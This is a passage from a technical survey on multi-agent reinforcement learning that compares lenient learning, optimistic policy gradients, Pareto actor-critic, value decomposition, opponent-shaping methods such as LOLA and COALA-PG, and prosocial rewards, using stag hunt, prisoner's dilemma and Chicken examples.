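| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Without noise, all three remedies work almost perfectly. With noise everywhere, only lenient learning does well among these four. Wei and Luke also tested a method that swings between optimistic and neutral estimates, which came close to lenient learning with 8,723.

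Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game, including lenient learning, which was their own. For lenient learning, they set θ to ten million in the game without noise, so agents ignored practically all bad results for the first 3,000 uses of an action. They set it to 10 in the noisiest game. Without knowing how noisy the rewards were, someone would not know which setting to choose.

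Optimistic learners can also do worse than ordinary Q-learning. In another of their games, chance affected which state followed the agents' actions, so a rare lucky outcome could make a bad choice look good. Ordinary Q-learning found the right policy in 5,337 runs, compared with 2,737 for hysteretic Q-learning and 2,272 for distributed Q-learning. Lenient learning found it in 7,332.

Lenient learners have other weaknesses. They learn slowly, and they depend on their initial estimates. If an estimate starts too high, nearly every reward counts as a bad result and the agent doesn't correct it. They can also lose a good equilibrium after finding it. In one noisy run, both agents had come to prefer A, but one agent's exploration lowered the other's estimate of A, and they ended at C. Wei and Luke reduced this problem by making agents stop exploring once their temperature fell far enough. Larger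 teams are more vulnerable because it is more likely that at least one agent is exploring. If 20 agents each explore 5% of the time, all of them play their preferred action in only 36% of rounds.

### Optimistic policy gradients

Designers can build the same optimism into policy gradients. A typical policy gradient method makes an action more likely if its reward was higher than the agent expected, and less likely if it was lower. An optimistic version gives more weight to the higher outcomes, for example by shrinking the downward corrections. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets optimism as a preference for risk, and reports that optimistic variants of PPO reduce relative overgeneralisation while still allowing agents to converge to an optimal policy. The bonus that Liu and Fang gave their stag hunters for actions with high potential returns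 worked in a similar way.

Shrinking the corrections may not be enough on its own. Two agents that choose at random in the climbing game average −3.4 per round. Even if they ignore every reward below this average, agent 1's gains over it come to 6.0 per trial of A and 7.1 per trial of C, so its first step still favours C. The expected reward is so low that even a 0 counts as a gain. If the agent expected 5 instead, its gains against the same random partner would be 2.0 per trial of A and 0.3 per trial of C.

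Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the partner's current behaviour from the comparison. Their method, Pareto-AC, is for no-conflict games, in which the outcomes that are best for one agent are best for all. These include games with a shared reward and the stag hunt used as the running example.

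During training, a critic learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) for each state *s*, each action *a* of the agent and each combination *b* of the other agents' actions. The agent then judges its own action by the best case,

*Q*⁺(*s*, *a*) = the maximum of *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) over all *b*,

and changes its policy parameters φ in proportion to

[*Q*⁺(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)] × ∇ log π(*a* | *o*).

π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of choosing *a* after observing *o*, and *V*(*s*) is the value the agent expects from state *s* under the same optimistic assumption. In the stag hunt, this assumption replaces β, the partner's actual probability of hunting stag, with 1. The slope 3β − 2 becomes 1, so the agent moves towards stag whatever its partner is doing. The critic needs every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

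Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms, using five runs of each. Only Pareto-AC reached a best equilibrium in all three of the penalty game, the two-agent climbing game and the three-agent climbing game. MAPPO, a widely used version of PPO for teams, did so in the penalty game but in neither climbing game.

They also tested small grid worlds that penalise uncoordinated attempts. In a foraging task, two agents get 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto-AC and an approximation of it achieved returns significantly above zero. In a three-agent version, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO and the approximation reached about 0.6. In a task where two agents push a boulder, Pareto-AC had negative returns for the first half of training and then overtook every other method, as one would expect from agents that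 keep trying a joint action while they are still being penalised for it.

Pareto-AC solved all 21 types of no-conflict game with two players and two actions. Fifteen of these don't test equilibrium selection, because they have only one equilibrium. But Pareto-AC also solved the three that ordinary methods did not solve consistently, all of which resemble the stag hunt.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The agent must maximize over every combination of the others' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. The approximation avoids this by adding up values for individual agents and pairs of agents. It therefore cannot represent a reward that depends jointly on three agents, which is probably why it failed in the three-agent climbing game. It worked in StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents, but those battles did not combine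 high rewards with high risks, and other algorithms could win them too. Even with unlimited computation, a large team may never try the rare joint action that works, and until it does, the critic cannot learn that action's high value.

Repeatedly taking maxima also inflates the critic's estimates. Adding the critic's optimistic forecast after only one step of real rewards made the foraging agents overestimate their returns and do worse. Using real rewards from at least two steps before adding the forecast solved this.

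Pareto-AC's central assumption fails when interests differ. In Chicken, a driver who stays on course gets 7 if the other swerves, while one who swerves gets at most 6. Two drivers who each assume the other will swerve would both stay on course and crash. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two equally optimistic players would each defect in the hope of getting 4, and both would get 2.

Optimism can also fail in a no-conflict game if the partner learns differently. A Pareto-AC agent would keep hunting stag with a partner that always hunts hare, and would get 0 each time. Wei and Luke cite a 2006 study in which lenient learners coordinated easily with their own kind but had difficulty with other learners.

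### Several equally good outcomes

A team of optimistic agents can still fail when the game has more than one best outcome. In the penalty game, actions A and C can both earn 10, so an optimist has no reason to prefer either. Two optimists may therefore choose differently and incur the penalty, which is why Claus and Boutilier's most optimistic agents did badly in this game. When the agents instead multiplied an action's best result by the estimated chance that the partner would match it, they reached a best outcome every time.

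Christianos and colleagues saw the same failure in Friends Q-learning, which makes the same assumption about teammates as Pareto-AC but learns values instead of a policy. It solved both climbing games but failed the penalty game. They attribute Pareto-AC's success in the penalty game to its policy network, which can settle on one of the equivalent outcomes. The update rule gives A and C the same value whatever the partner does, so it can't explain that success alone.

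Value decomposition, a popular way to train teams, also has trouble when there are several best outcomes. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced a network that learns to split the team's value into a separate value for each agent. One aim was to stop agents from learning from spurious rewards, which can arise when an agent sees only part of its environment. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own value function.

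This works only if those separate choices always form a best joint action. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this cannot be guaranteed in a game with two actions, 1 and 2, where the team gets 1 if the agents choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If agent 1's values rank action 1 above action 2, the pair (2, 1) cannot count as a best joint action, although it is one. The same problem arises if agent 2 ranks one action above the other. If both agents rank their actions equally, (1, 1) is rated as highly as (1, 2), although its reward is 0. In the simplest version, where the agents' values add up to the team's value, the closest fit gives every pair a value of 0.5.

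A method that cannot represent the whole table may still find a good pair of actions. Christianos and colleagues found that QPLEX, a value decomposition method covered by Fu and colleagues' proof, reached an optimal outcome in the penalty game. This may be because agents stop sampling all pairs equally once they begin to favour one, so the method has to fit only the part of the table they visit.

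Policy gradient methods do not have to represent the whole table. If the agents choose action 1 with probabilities x and y, the slopes of the expected reward are 1 − 2y for the first agent and 1 − 2x for the second. Once one agent chooses action 1 more than half the time, the other's slope becomes negative and its updates move it towards action 2. They settle on one of the two best pairs, depending on their starting point and the sampling noise. This requires the agents to have different policies. If they share one policy, as many systems do to save memory, both choose action 1 with the same probability x, so they differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half.

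Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. The best possible score was −0.48. Policy gradient reached this score when the agents had separate policies, or when they shared a policy that took each agent's identity number as an input. A shared policy without this input scored −0.64, and two value decomposition methods scored −1.18 and −1.48.

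Results from larger games are harder to interpret because policy gradient and value decomposition differ in many ways besides how they handle several optima. Policy gradient with identity numbers matched or beat a leading value decomposition method on nine of ten StarCraft maps. Policy gradient also won five of six comparisons in football scenarios. In the sixth, a simple passing and shooting exercise, it scored in about half of its attempts, while value decomposition scored in more than 80%. Fu and colleagues suspect that policy gradient converged to a poor local optimum because the game also rewarded moving the ball closer to the goal.

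The two-action game is special because any equilibrium that attracts policy gradient there is also a best outcome, so it does not matter which one the agents reach. The climbing game also has a worse equilibrium that attracts learners, and MAPPO failed to avoid it.

Agents can learn all the best outcomes if they choose in sequence and each sees the earlier choices. Their choices then no longer have to be statistically independent, the restriction that kept separate hare hunters from moving to stag together. In a game where four agents had to choose four different actions, agents with separate policies always settled on one of the 24 solutions, whereas agents that chose in sequence learned all 24. However, agents that choose in sequence must communicate at every step, and Fu and colleagues found that they learned more slowly, especially in large teams.

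### What current benchmarks can show

Popular team benchmarks are a poor guide to how well current methods avoid relative overgeneralisation. According to *Certifying cooperation* (2026), programs that generate new team tasks rarely check that a task needs cooperation. Some accept any layout with a joint solution, including layouts that one agent could finish alone. Even the hardest level of MEAL, which generates kitchens for the cooking game Overcooked, doesn't guarantee that the cooking and delivering require more than one agent.

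*Certifying cooperation* proposes a generator that does certify this. Its experiments also confirm an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Relative overgeneralisation would produce this tendency, but tasks an agent can finish alone may also just be easier to discover.

The clearest performance figures still come from older work. Small games without noise are essentially solved. Lenient learning finds the best pair of actions in about 90% of runs of the fully noisy climbing game, with settings tuned to that game. Christianos and colleagues got good results with neural networks on tasks with heavy penalties, in grid worlds with two or three agents.

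## Self-interested agents that anticipate each other's learning

Optimistic learners coordinate well when the agents' interests align. When interests differ, an agent needs a reason beyond optimism to cooperate, and its partner's learning can provide one. An agent's current actions affect what a learning partner does later, and the agent can account for that effect when it updates its own policy. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the goal is to cooperate with the "opponent".

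### How independent learners come to defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so an agent could in principle learn tit-for-tat. The agents gave future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones. In each round, both agents got −1 if they cooperated and −2 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got −3.

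Independent learners that followed the exact gradient of their own return averaged −1.98 per round, so they defected almost all the time. Early in training, a partner with a random policy does not respond consistently to an agent's last move, so cooperating brings no reliable reward later, while defecting earns 1 more immediately. Both agents defect more often, and soon neither has a partner that would reward cooperation.

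Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied independent Q-learners with neural networks in gridworlds where cooperating or defecting takes many steps instead of a single choice. In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples, and each can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing gives no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

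Leibo and colleagues classified this game by matching aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and tabulating the average rewards. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Depending on the settings, its payoff table could be a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a game of Chicken. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

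However, independent learners do not always learn to defect, and the payoffs only partly explain whether they do. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks' ability to learn the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

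In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. Patience makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Gathering it also helps agents discover the delayed reward for removing a rival.

### Learning through the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). Let θ₁ be the agent's policy parameters, θ₂ its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it would get after its partner's next update,

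V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters, and η is the step size that the agent expects its partner to use. If this step is small, the return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The agent then differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. The first term gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second adds something because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, as the partner's best direction depends on what the agent does. Foerster and colleagues differentiate only that factor and hold ∇₂V₁ fixed, so the agent follows

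∇₁V₁ + η × (∇₂V₁) × (∇₁∇₂V₂).

The extra term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a shift in its partner's policy by how much changing its own policy would strengthen the partner's incentive to make that shift.

In the running stag hunt, let the agent hunt stag with probability x and its partner with probability y. The partner's slope is 3x − 2, which increases by 3 for each unit of x. The agent's return increases by 3x for each unit of y. The agent's own slope therefore becomes

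3y − 2 + 9ηx.

Two learners that start at 0.5 now have a slope of −0.5 + 4.5η, so they move towards stag if η is above about 0.11. If starting points are uniformly distributed, the share that reaches stag rises from 22% for plain gradient learners to 47% when η is 0.1 and 65% when η is 0.2.

Two agents that always hunt hare keep doing so, however large η is, because the extra term is zero when x is zero. A hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by getting its partner to hunt stag.

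In the Trigger example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent that always defects does gain if its partner switches to Trigger. It gets 7 if its partner plays Trigger and 5 if its partner always defects, a difference of 2. The partner loses 1 by playing Trigger against a defector but gains 0.5 by playing it against another Trigger player. If the agent switches from defection to Trigger, its partner's incentive to play Trigger therefore rises by 1.5. LOLA's extra term is 1.5 × 2 × η, or 3η. The ordinary slope at mutual defection is −1, so two LOLA agents leave mutual defection if η is above 1/3.

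The same calculation shows why the method favours reciprocity over unconditional cooperation. Against an agent that always cooperates, the partner gets 10 by always defecting and 7.5 by playing Trigger, so its incentive to play Trigger is −2.5. If the agent switched from always defecting to always cooperating, that incentive would fall by 1.5, from −1 to −2.5, so the extra term is negative. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the agent cannot change its partner's incentive to defect, so the extra term is zero.

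In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 for full cooperation, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they averaged −1.17. In matching pennies, LOLA agents with exact gradients learned to play the equilibrium almost every time instead of circling it.

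Foerster and colleagues then tested agents in a gridworld called the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

### What later versions repaired

A LOLA agent's update assumes that its partner will take an ordinary gradient step, which is false when the partner is also a LOLA agent. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as though it could steer the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA agents can even move away from a stable fixed point of the original game.

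*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) introduced SOS, a correction that mixes LOLA with LookAhead, an older rule in which an agent anticipates its partner's next step but does not try to influence it. SOS keeps all of the shaping term unless it opposes LookAhead's direction, in which case SOS reduces the term until the combined update points the same way as LookAhead. This ensures that agents settle only at resting points of the original game, but they still misjudge how their partner learns.

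One response is for an agent to assume that its partner is a LOLA agent, or a LOLA agent that assumes this in turn, and so on. Willi and colleagues found that this can increase the mismatch between expected and actual updates. In one simple game with a large assumed step, their measure of this mismatch rose from 128 for ordinary LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth level. Their method, COLA, trains neural networks to output a pair of updates that are each correct given the other.

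COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA's agents came close to the highest total payoff but did not find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that even consistent updates can fail to preserve stable resting points. This contradicts researchers' earlier explanation that LOLA fails to preserve them because its agents have mistaken expectations.

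LOLA's results also depend on how the policy represents probabilities. If both agents in the stag hunt use a softmax, the extra term in the slope shrinks from 9ηx to 9ηx × y²(1 − y)². At even odds the term is one sixteenth as large, so the agents move towards stag only if η exceeds 1.78 instead of 0.11. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses this with POLA, which limits how far an agent's behaviour changes in each update instead of how far its parameters change.

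The step size an agent assumes for its partner matters in every version. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports 100 runs of a prisoner's dilemma for each of several assumed step sizes. LOLA agents always defected when they assumed a much smaller step than their partner took, and cooperated almost every time when they assumed about three times the real step. An agent that used its partner's exact learning rule would therefore not have used the best setting.

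### How much the better basin grows

These experiments mostly measured how much agents earned after training. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured how opponent shaping affects equilibrium selection. They chose a target equilibrium by an outside standard, such as payoff dominance. Their measure, the basin-entry probability, is the chance that, after a fixed number of updates, the agents' policies are close enough to the target for ordinary policy gradient to converge there.

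Shcherbinin and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG, a method introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2021 that accounts for several future updates. They split its update into the ordinary policy gradient and two corrections. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects its partner's later updates. They then trained agents with each correction alone and with both, using 100 random starts.

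| Method | Stag hunt: runs ending in cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs ending in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

Only the peer-learning correction made a clear difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is well beyond what chance would explain. In the stag hunt, the 95% intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. On a 21-by-21 grid of starting probabilities, the share of starts that reached stag rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. Meta-MAPG succeeded at 72 starts where policy gradient usually failed, and the reverse never happened. Most of the gains lay along the border between policy gradient's two basins of attraction, where a small change of direction is enough to lead to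 the other equilibrium.

Strengthening the correction steadily raised the share, from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% at the strongest setting. Larger steps do not explain the gain, since rescaling the steps of ordinary policy gradient to match the corrected ones barely changed its share.

The correction helps only if it pushes agents towards the target, a condition that Shcherbinin and colleagues call local alignment. In their theorem, the correction must pull policies near the target back more strongly the further they stray. They measured this only indirectly, by comparing the direction of the first correction with the direction towards all-stag. The average was 0.83, on a scale where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

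Alignment is easy in a stag hunt because an agent is never worse off when its partner hunts stag more often. In the running game, the LOLA term, 9ηx, is positive unless the probability of hunting stag is exactly zero, so it pushes both agents towards stag.

In Chicken, the same reasoning leads to disaster. A driver gains when the other swerves, and can make swerving more attractive to the other by staying on course. With the payoffs used earlier (0 each for a crash), let x and y be the two drivers' probabilities of staying on course. The first driver's slope is then

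1 − 3y + η(12 + 9x).

If η is 0.2, this is positive for every x and y. Two LOLA drivers therefore learn to stay on course from any starting point, and they crash. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, since either driver could get 2 instead of 0 by swerving.

Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend fading out the correction because, although the own-learning correction disappears at an equilibrium, the peer-learning correction may not. Agents that keep it can therefore settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Under the recommended schedule, the correction steers the agents at first and then shrinks to zero. If the agents have already entered the basin of attraction of a good equilibrium, ordinary policy gradient then takes them to it.

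In their stag hunt, fading made no measurable difference. Over 80 runs, agents reached stag 42.5% of the time with fading and 41.25% without. This may be because, as in the running game, the correction at all-stag pushes both agents further towards stag, where they already are, so it does not move the equilibrium.

The stag hunt is also an imperfect test of the theorem, because the proof assumes that all gradients are zero at the target equilibrium. In the running game, the slope at all-stag is 1, and under a softmax the agents can approach all-stag but never reach it. The experiments show that the better basin can grow, but not that it grows for the reason given in the theorem.

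The results with neural networks are much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents on a layout of Overcooked in which neither cook can make soup alone, with 25 runs per method. Agents with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary PPO and 2.71 for agents with both corrections. But one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of the 4.77, and ordinary PPO learned the task in more runs. The median return was zero for every method.

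When agents used the correction for a fixed period and then dropped it, none of the 25 runs succeeded, probably because few had entered a good basin by then. Three other team tasks showed no clear difference between methods, and in a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma every method ended in mutual defection. The neural experiments also used only a rough approximation of the corrections, so they don't establish whether the method works at this scale.

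### Shaping without second derivatives

All of these methods differentiate through the partner's update, which requires second derivatives that are noisy when agents estimate them from play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this among LOLA's main limitations, along with needing to know the partner's learning rule and looking only one update ahead. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, which instead treats the partner's learning as part of the environment. An agent plays many games with a partner that updates between them, and learns to maximise its total reward over the series.

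Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive an exact policy gradient for this problem, which they call COALA-PG. Their agent remembers all the games in a series, so it can see traces of its partner's learning. The partner learns from batches of B games played in parallel. For each action, the agent multiplies the usual policy-gradient direction by

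(1/B) × the rest of this game's reward + the average reward from later games across the whole batch.

The second part replaces the second derivative. If an action affects what the partner learns, the effect appears in later rewards, so the agent doesn't need to know how the partner updates. It needs the average of these rewards over the whole batch because one action slightly changes the partner's next policy, which then affects all B games. Meulemans and colleagues add up the games' contributions instead of averaging them, since otherwise the effect of a single action would vanish in a large batch.

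These agents first learned to exploit independent learners by extortion, a strategy of rewarding a partner just enough to make cooperation its best response while keeping most of the benefit. When two extorting agents then learned against each other, they came to cooperate. Each agent's strategy gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and neither could exploit the other the way it had exploited independent learners.

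Learning-aware agents trained only with each other remained in mutual defection because none could observe another learning from one game to the next. In a mixed group, independent learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to abandon defection, and the learning-aware agents gave each other a reason to abandon extortion. Permanent mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium when training used this mixed group.

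Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain when LOLA works. A LOLA agent that looks only a few steps ahead tries to shape a modeled learner that still closely resembles its actual partner, another LOLA agent. If it looks many steps ahead, it instead models its partner as an ordinary learner that it can extort. Two such agents tried to extort each other and earned little, so looking further ahead can make the outcome worse.

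COALA-PG was also tested in a gridworld where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and where agents can temporarily freeze each other. Compared with agents trained with earlier methods, pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less often and received more reward.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, builds reciprocity into the learning update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, the agent multiplies the other agent's advantage by the sum of its own recent advantages, then adds the result to its own advantage. The agent therefore favours actions that help the other when its own recent play has gone better than expected, and actions that hurt the other when it has gone worse. The method works with PPO and with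 more than two agents.

### Inferring what kind of partner this is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that agents may not need a special shaping rule. They trained neural networks that process the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The agent didn't know which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

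Agents trained this way learned to cooperate, under a standard policy gradient method and under a new one based on predicting how the game would continue. Weis and colleagues then tested each step of their explanation. Agents trained only against fixed opponents learned to find a good response within a game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When two extortionists trained together, they became more cooperative, as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that adapts within a game therefore takes the place of the independent learner, even though its parameters don't change during the game.

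When Weis and colleagues told agents at the start which opponent they faced, the agents ended in mutual defection. This comparison is the most informative because these agents trained against the same variety of opponents and differed only in not having to infer who they were playing. Agents trained only against another learner defected too, but they also skipped some preliminary training. The evidence all comes from a single two-player game. It is promising for larger systems mainly because ordinary sequence models already adapt to what they have just seen.

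### Costs and objections

The most practical objection is that an agent rarely knows its partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. It can fit a model to its partner's actions instead, but this works less well. When LOLA agents had to do this in the Coin Game, the share of coins they collected that matched their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training a neural network, DUOS, to produce the agent's policy updates. Once trained, DUOS needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has observed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of DUOS starting from new random policies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches.

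This moves the computation to an earlier stage. A version of DUOS that Lee and colleagues trained only against itself needed 256,000 simulated learning histories in the prisoner's dilemma, and a comparable version of M-FOS needed about 2.8 million. LOLA has no preliminary stage, but Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games to estimate its gradients. Lee and colleagues excluded Advantage Alignment and another published method from their comparison because neither method passed their checks against the original results.

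Opponent shaping can also exploit simpler learners. Against an independent learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS got its partner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. LOLA's exploitation was milder. Foerster and colleagues report these average rewards per round for the agent named in each row:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
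|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An independent learner earns less than the LOLA agent it faces, but more than it would with another independent learner. An agent earns more with LOLA whichever of the two methods its partner uses. If two designers each had to choose one of these methods for this game, the only equilibrium would therefore be for both to choose LOLA, and both agents would earn more than if they were independent learners.

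Anticipating other agents' learning does not help in all games. In Lee and colleagues' tournament of Chicken, independent learners scored higher than LOLA agents. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, had learned to stay on course against independent learners, which yielded. When they met each other or copies of themselves, they still stayed on course and did badly. DUOS did not yield to M-FOS or SHAPER either, and mostly crashed.

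In the tournament's repeated stag hunt, mutual stag gave each agent 4, and hunting hare against a stag hunter gave 3. SHAPER, M-FOS and LOLA all earned more with copies of themselves than independent learners did, but a fourth shaping method, Reciprocator, earned less. The advantage was modest when agents played all the others. M-FOS came first with about 3.67 per round, and the published scores imply about 3.3 for independent learners. DUOS, which used a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, outscored each opponent it faced but came fifth with 3.42. It could outscore a partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunted stag, which gave both agents less than mutual stag would have.

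Even with both corrections, Meta-MAPG failed to reach cooperation from 57% of starts on the stag hunt grid and in 63% of runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A stronger correction helps in the stag hunt, but an agent would have to know which game it was playing to strengthen it safely. The assumed step size that brings 65% of starts to stag in the running example makes every pair of drivers crash in Chicken.

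## Changing the rewards or the training population

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule. A designer can instead keep the rule and change the agent's rewards or the other agents it trains with. Either change can make a good equilibrium easier to reach, but the agents may behave differently once the original conditions return.

### Agents that value each other's reward

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* studies agents that care about their partner's reward as well as their own. Each agent maximises

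(1 − w) × its own reward + w × its partner's reward,

where w is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that values both rewards equally.

In the running game, suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. An agent that hunts stag instead of hare changes its own expected reward by 3q − 2. It also raises its partner's by 3q, because a partner hunting stag gets 3 instead of 0, while a partner hunting hare gets 2 either way. With weight w on the partner's reward and 1 − w on the agent's own, the total gain is 3q − 2(1 − w), so stag is better when q is above 2(1 − w)/3. With equal weights the threshold is 1/3, half the 2/3 threshold for a selfish agent. An agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards has the same threshold as one with equal weights, since the sum is twice the average.

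If two plain gradient learners both maximise the sum of their rewards, the border between the basins moves from x + y = 4/3 to x + y = 2/3. The starting points below the new border form a triangle with area 2/9, so the share of starting points that reach stag rises from 22% to 78%.

A designer often controls only one of the agents. If the first agent maximises the sum of both rewards and the second is selfish, x changes at the rate 6y − 2 and y at the rate 3x − 2. The border is then a straight line through the saddle at (2/3, 1/3) with a slope of −1/√2, and the 55% of starts that lie above it lead to stag. If the first agent maximises the average instead, its steps are half as large and the share is 50%. Learning speed affects the share because, when both agents start near even odds, the prosocial one moves towards stag while the selfish one moves towards hare. The faster the prosocial agent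 learns, the larger the share, up to a limit of 2/3.

The paper proves that in every two-player, two-action stag hunt, stag's basin grows as either agent gives more weight to the other's reward. If both agents weigh the two rewards equally, the threshold is always below one half, however dangerous it is to hunt stag alone. They count the lone hunter's loss in full whichever of them suffers it, so hunting hare beside a stag hunter is as bad to them as hunting stag beside a hare hunter. In the harshest game from the PPO experiments described earlier, where a lone stag hunter got −100, equal weights lower the threshold from 99% to 49% and raise the share of starts that reach stag from 0.02% to 53%.

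In the paper's matrix experiments, the payoff was 2 for hunting the stag together, 1 for foraging, and varied for hunting alone. Selfish policy gradient learners did badly. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither change guaranteed success.

### When concern for others is not enough

A single prosocial agent has less influence in a larger group, and how much less depends on who interacts with whom. In the paper's experiment, five agents each chose one action to play against all their neighbours. When four agents played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted stag. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial made little difference.

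The payoffs in the running example show why. If the central agent always hunts stag, stag is the best choice for each of the others, since they have no other partner. If all five agents are connected to each other, stag is the best choice for a selfish agent only if its four partners hunt stag at least 67% of the time on average. If one of those partners always hunts stag, the other three must still do so at least 56% of the time on average.

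In another game, each of five players received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Coordination remained poor even when every agent was prosocial and the multiplier was high. Effort above the group's minimum helps nobody, so a prosocial player has nearly as much reason to hold back as a selfish one. If the multiplier is 2 and players can choose only full effort or none, a selfish player should choose full effort only if each of the other four has more than an 84% chance of doing the same. For a player that gives the group's average reward as much weight as its own, the threshold falls only to 74%.

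The paper also trained neural networks on games played on a five-by-five grid. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Agents moving at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they soon experience the benefit of waiting. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to do the same. Making a single agent prosocial improved the results.

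Making only one agent prosocial helped little in the grid version of the stag hunt. Catching the stag together gave each agent 5 points, a plant gave 1, and an agent that met the stag alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so a joint catch required the other agent to wander onto the same square at the same moment. The nearest agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, even if it valued its partner's reward. Making both agents prosocial worked better, because each then had a reason to join in and spare the other the penalty. In a version where the stag ran away, valuing joint success more did not help, because the agents hardly ever caught the stag together and so never learned to hunt it.

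The paper lists other drawbacks. Rewards that depend on a partner's payoff vary more, which can slow learning. If the partner will never learn to hunt stag, a selfish agent does better.

### Training under randomised rewards

When hunting stag alone is very dangerous, gradient learners may need thousands of random restarts to find the equilibrium where everyone hunts stag. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* changes the rewards at each restart instead of only the starting policies. The method draws a set of reward functions at random and trains a pair of agents under each. It then scores every pair under the true rewards and trains the best pair further under those rewards.

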